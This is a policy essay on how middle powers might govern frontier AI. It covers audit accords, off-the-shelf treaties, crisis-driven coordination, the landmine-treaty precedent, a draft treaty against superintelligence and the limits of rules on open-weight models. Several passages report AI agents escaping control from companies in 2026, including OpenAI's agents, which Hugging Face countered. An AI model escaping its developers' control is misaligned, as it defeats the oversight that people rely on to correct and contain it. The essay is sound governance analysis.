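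The weakness is that, under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the reports or send them to a government. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set their own standards and best practices. If they settle on weak standards first, the middle powers will be trying to replace standards that every large developer already uses. AISI would therefore do better to publish rough methods in January than to wait until November to polish them.

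### An institution ready to join

Middle powers could also build an institution now and hope that the great powers join when their interests change. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties, which governments draft in calm times and keep until a crisis or a change in politics makes agreement possible. Governments would settle the scope and main duties first, write the rest in separate modules that they could combine to suit the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. They could leave arguments about money and sovereignty until the treaty is about to take effect.

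Chatham House's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down a family of coolants that warm the climate. They could move quickly once they were ready because a complete draft had existed for years. The example supports drafting early, but the United States had led that draft, and an AI treaty drafted in Oslo and Ottawa would lack that advantage.

The great powers may also demand changes before joining. Governments rewrote the seabed-mining rules in the UN's law of the sea in 1994, largely to satisfy the United States, which still hasn't joined. Founders can better prepare for late arrivals by making the first version useful to themselves. An office that collects incident reports from twenty countries would be useful even without the United States, which could join later.

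### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think that governments may make rapid progress only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore. They imagine AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, or an AI system that escapes control. In such a crisis, leaders have less time to argue, opponents find it harder to block a deal, and coordination seems more necessary. The researchers don't welcome a crisis, but they argue that one is likely to produce rules of some kind, and that governments without a plan will have to accept someone else's.

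Its historical cases are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. After the financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. After WannaCry, they strengthened their cyber agencies. The paper treats the pandemic as a warning, because the global response was disjointed and the dispute over the origin of the virus was damaging. The paper concludes that governments respond best when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist. It therefore calls for testing institutes like AISI to have formal powers in a crisis, and suggests that the international network host rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries.

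The advice is good even if the theory is wrong, and the theory has some problems. Looking at what followed three crises can't show how often governments agree without one. The Kigali Amendment, the paper's model for a treaty, didn't follow a sudden disaster. Chatham House also concedes that crises "guarantee neither progress on governance nor good practice".

The summer of 2026 provided a small test when AI agents escaped from several companies, although nobody died. Within about three months, the middle powers had their statement, Washington had its accord, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, which resembles the emergency back-channels the paper recommended. These responses came faster than the paper's pessimism would suggest, but none of the three imposed a legal duty on developers.

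A worse crisis might also drive countries apart. When American officials became worried about Fable 5 in June, they cut off every foreigner rather than call a meeting of allies. During the pandemic, many governments restricted exports of masks and vaccines before they shared them.

### The landmine treaty as a precedent

The best-known agreement made without the great powers is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet signatories destroyed more than 55 million mines and legal trade in them almost disappeared. The United States also changed its policy in 2014, when it said it would stop using the mines outside the Korean peninsula, but it reversed that policy in 2020 and agreed in 2024 to send mines to Ukraine.

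The comparison with the 1997 landmine treaty fails mainly because its signatories had mines to give up. Many had made, stored or laid them, so the treaty changed a great deal even though the largest armies ignored it. The September signatories have almost no frontier models, so even if all twenty promised never to build a dangerous one, OpenAI and Moonshot could carry on as before.

Mines were also cheap weapons of limited military value, and photographs of injured children made using them shameful. Frontier AI is extremely valuable to companies and armies, and most of the harm it has done so far has been to computer systems. Governments that believe they need it to win will be harder to shame into giving it up.

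Even the landmine treaty weakened when its members felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia and Finland left it in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack. All three signed the September statement less than a year later, and Finland's president was one of its sponsors. Their decision to leave the treaty was understandable, but it shows that countries may abandon a promise of restraint when a dangerous neighbour hasn't made the same one.

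### Could middle powers deter superintelligence?

Some proposals go much further than tests and reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose members would not build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to build it. They would also ban work that materially moves towards it, because nobody knows which advance would be the last step.

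Members would have to help one another "dissuade and prevent" such work in countries outside the treaty, or at least not get in the way. Only members could own or run the chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. The authors compare their plan with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but note that the nuclear treaty limits weapons that already exist, while theirs is meant to stop a threat from coming into existence.

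In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition. Middle powers could try to found it themselves and threaten anyone who builds superintelligence with the loss of trade, chipmaking machines and markets. That would depend on several things that are currently doubtful.

The coalition would need to detect forbidden work in time. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and nobody can yet reliably tell from outside what a company's chips are doing. Leicht observes that neither the United States nor China can currently bear the political consequences of making an agreement verifiable.

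The threatened punishment would also have to outweigh the expected gain. In the market-access example, a company weighs $2 billion against $1.5 billion. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a lasting advantage over every rival might accept almost any loss of trade to build it first. Deterrence works better on a government that already doubts it could control the result, so better evidence about the danger may do more than bigger sanctions.

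Finally, the members would have to punish countries that protect them. Eleven of the twenty September signatories belong to NATO and rely on the American military. The Netherlands would bear much of the cost of an embargo on chipmaking machines, and Estonia would be very unlikely to risk a dispute with Washington over one.

Middle powers can't enforce the draft's central promise on their own, but they could still develop its methods for tracking chips and checking how the chips are used.

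### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these rules don't reach open-weight models, even if the coalition is united. Losing market access matters to a developer that earns money from its users, but a developer may earn nothing when someone downloads a free model. If Britain banned Moonshot's latest open-weight model, the company would lose some paying customers, but copies would still circulate. A government can order websites and cloud companies not to host an untested model, which would stop most hospitals and banks from using it, but not a criminal with a copy and enough chips.

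Rules on closed models therefore delay access to dangerous skills. Epoch AI estimates that in October, open models were six to seven months behind the best models at hacking. If a coalition kept a dangerous hacking skill off the market completely, an open model would probably offer the same skill about half a year later. The delay would be worth very little unless governments used it to repair their software.

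Less restricted models also help defenders. Reuters reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council his company had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's escaped agents because it faced fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A coalition ban on every model with loose safeguards would have made that defence harder. It would also remove the fallback that many middle powers count on if Washington cuts them off again.

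Open models have one advantage for a coalition with no frontier developers. Once the parameters are public, AISI or a university in Nairobi can study the whole model, including how easily someone can strip out its safeguards, without asking the developer or the White House. But by then the findings can only help people defend themselves. To test a model before its release, middle powers need the cooperation of companies such as Moonshot. Norway and Finland could ask for this in their talks with Beijing, which would be an easy way to find out whether China means what it says about keeping AI under control.
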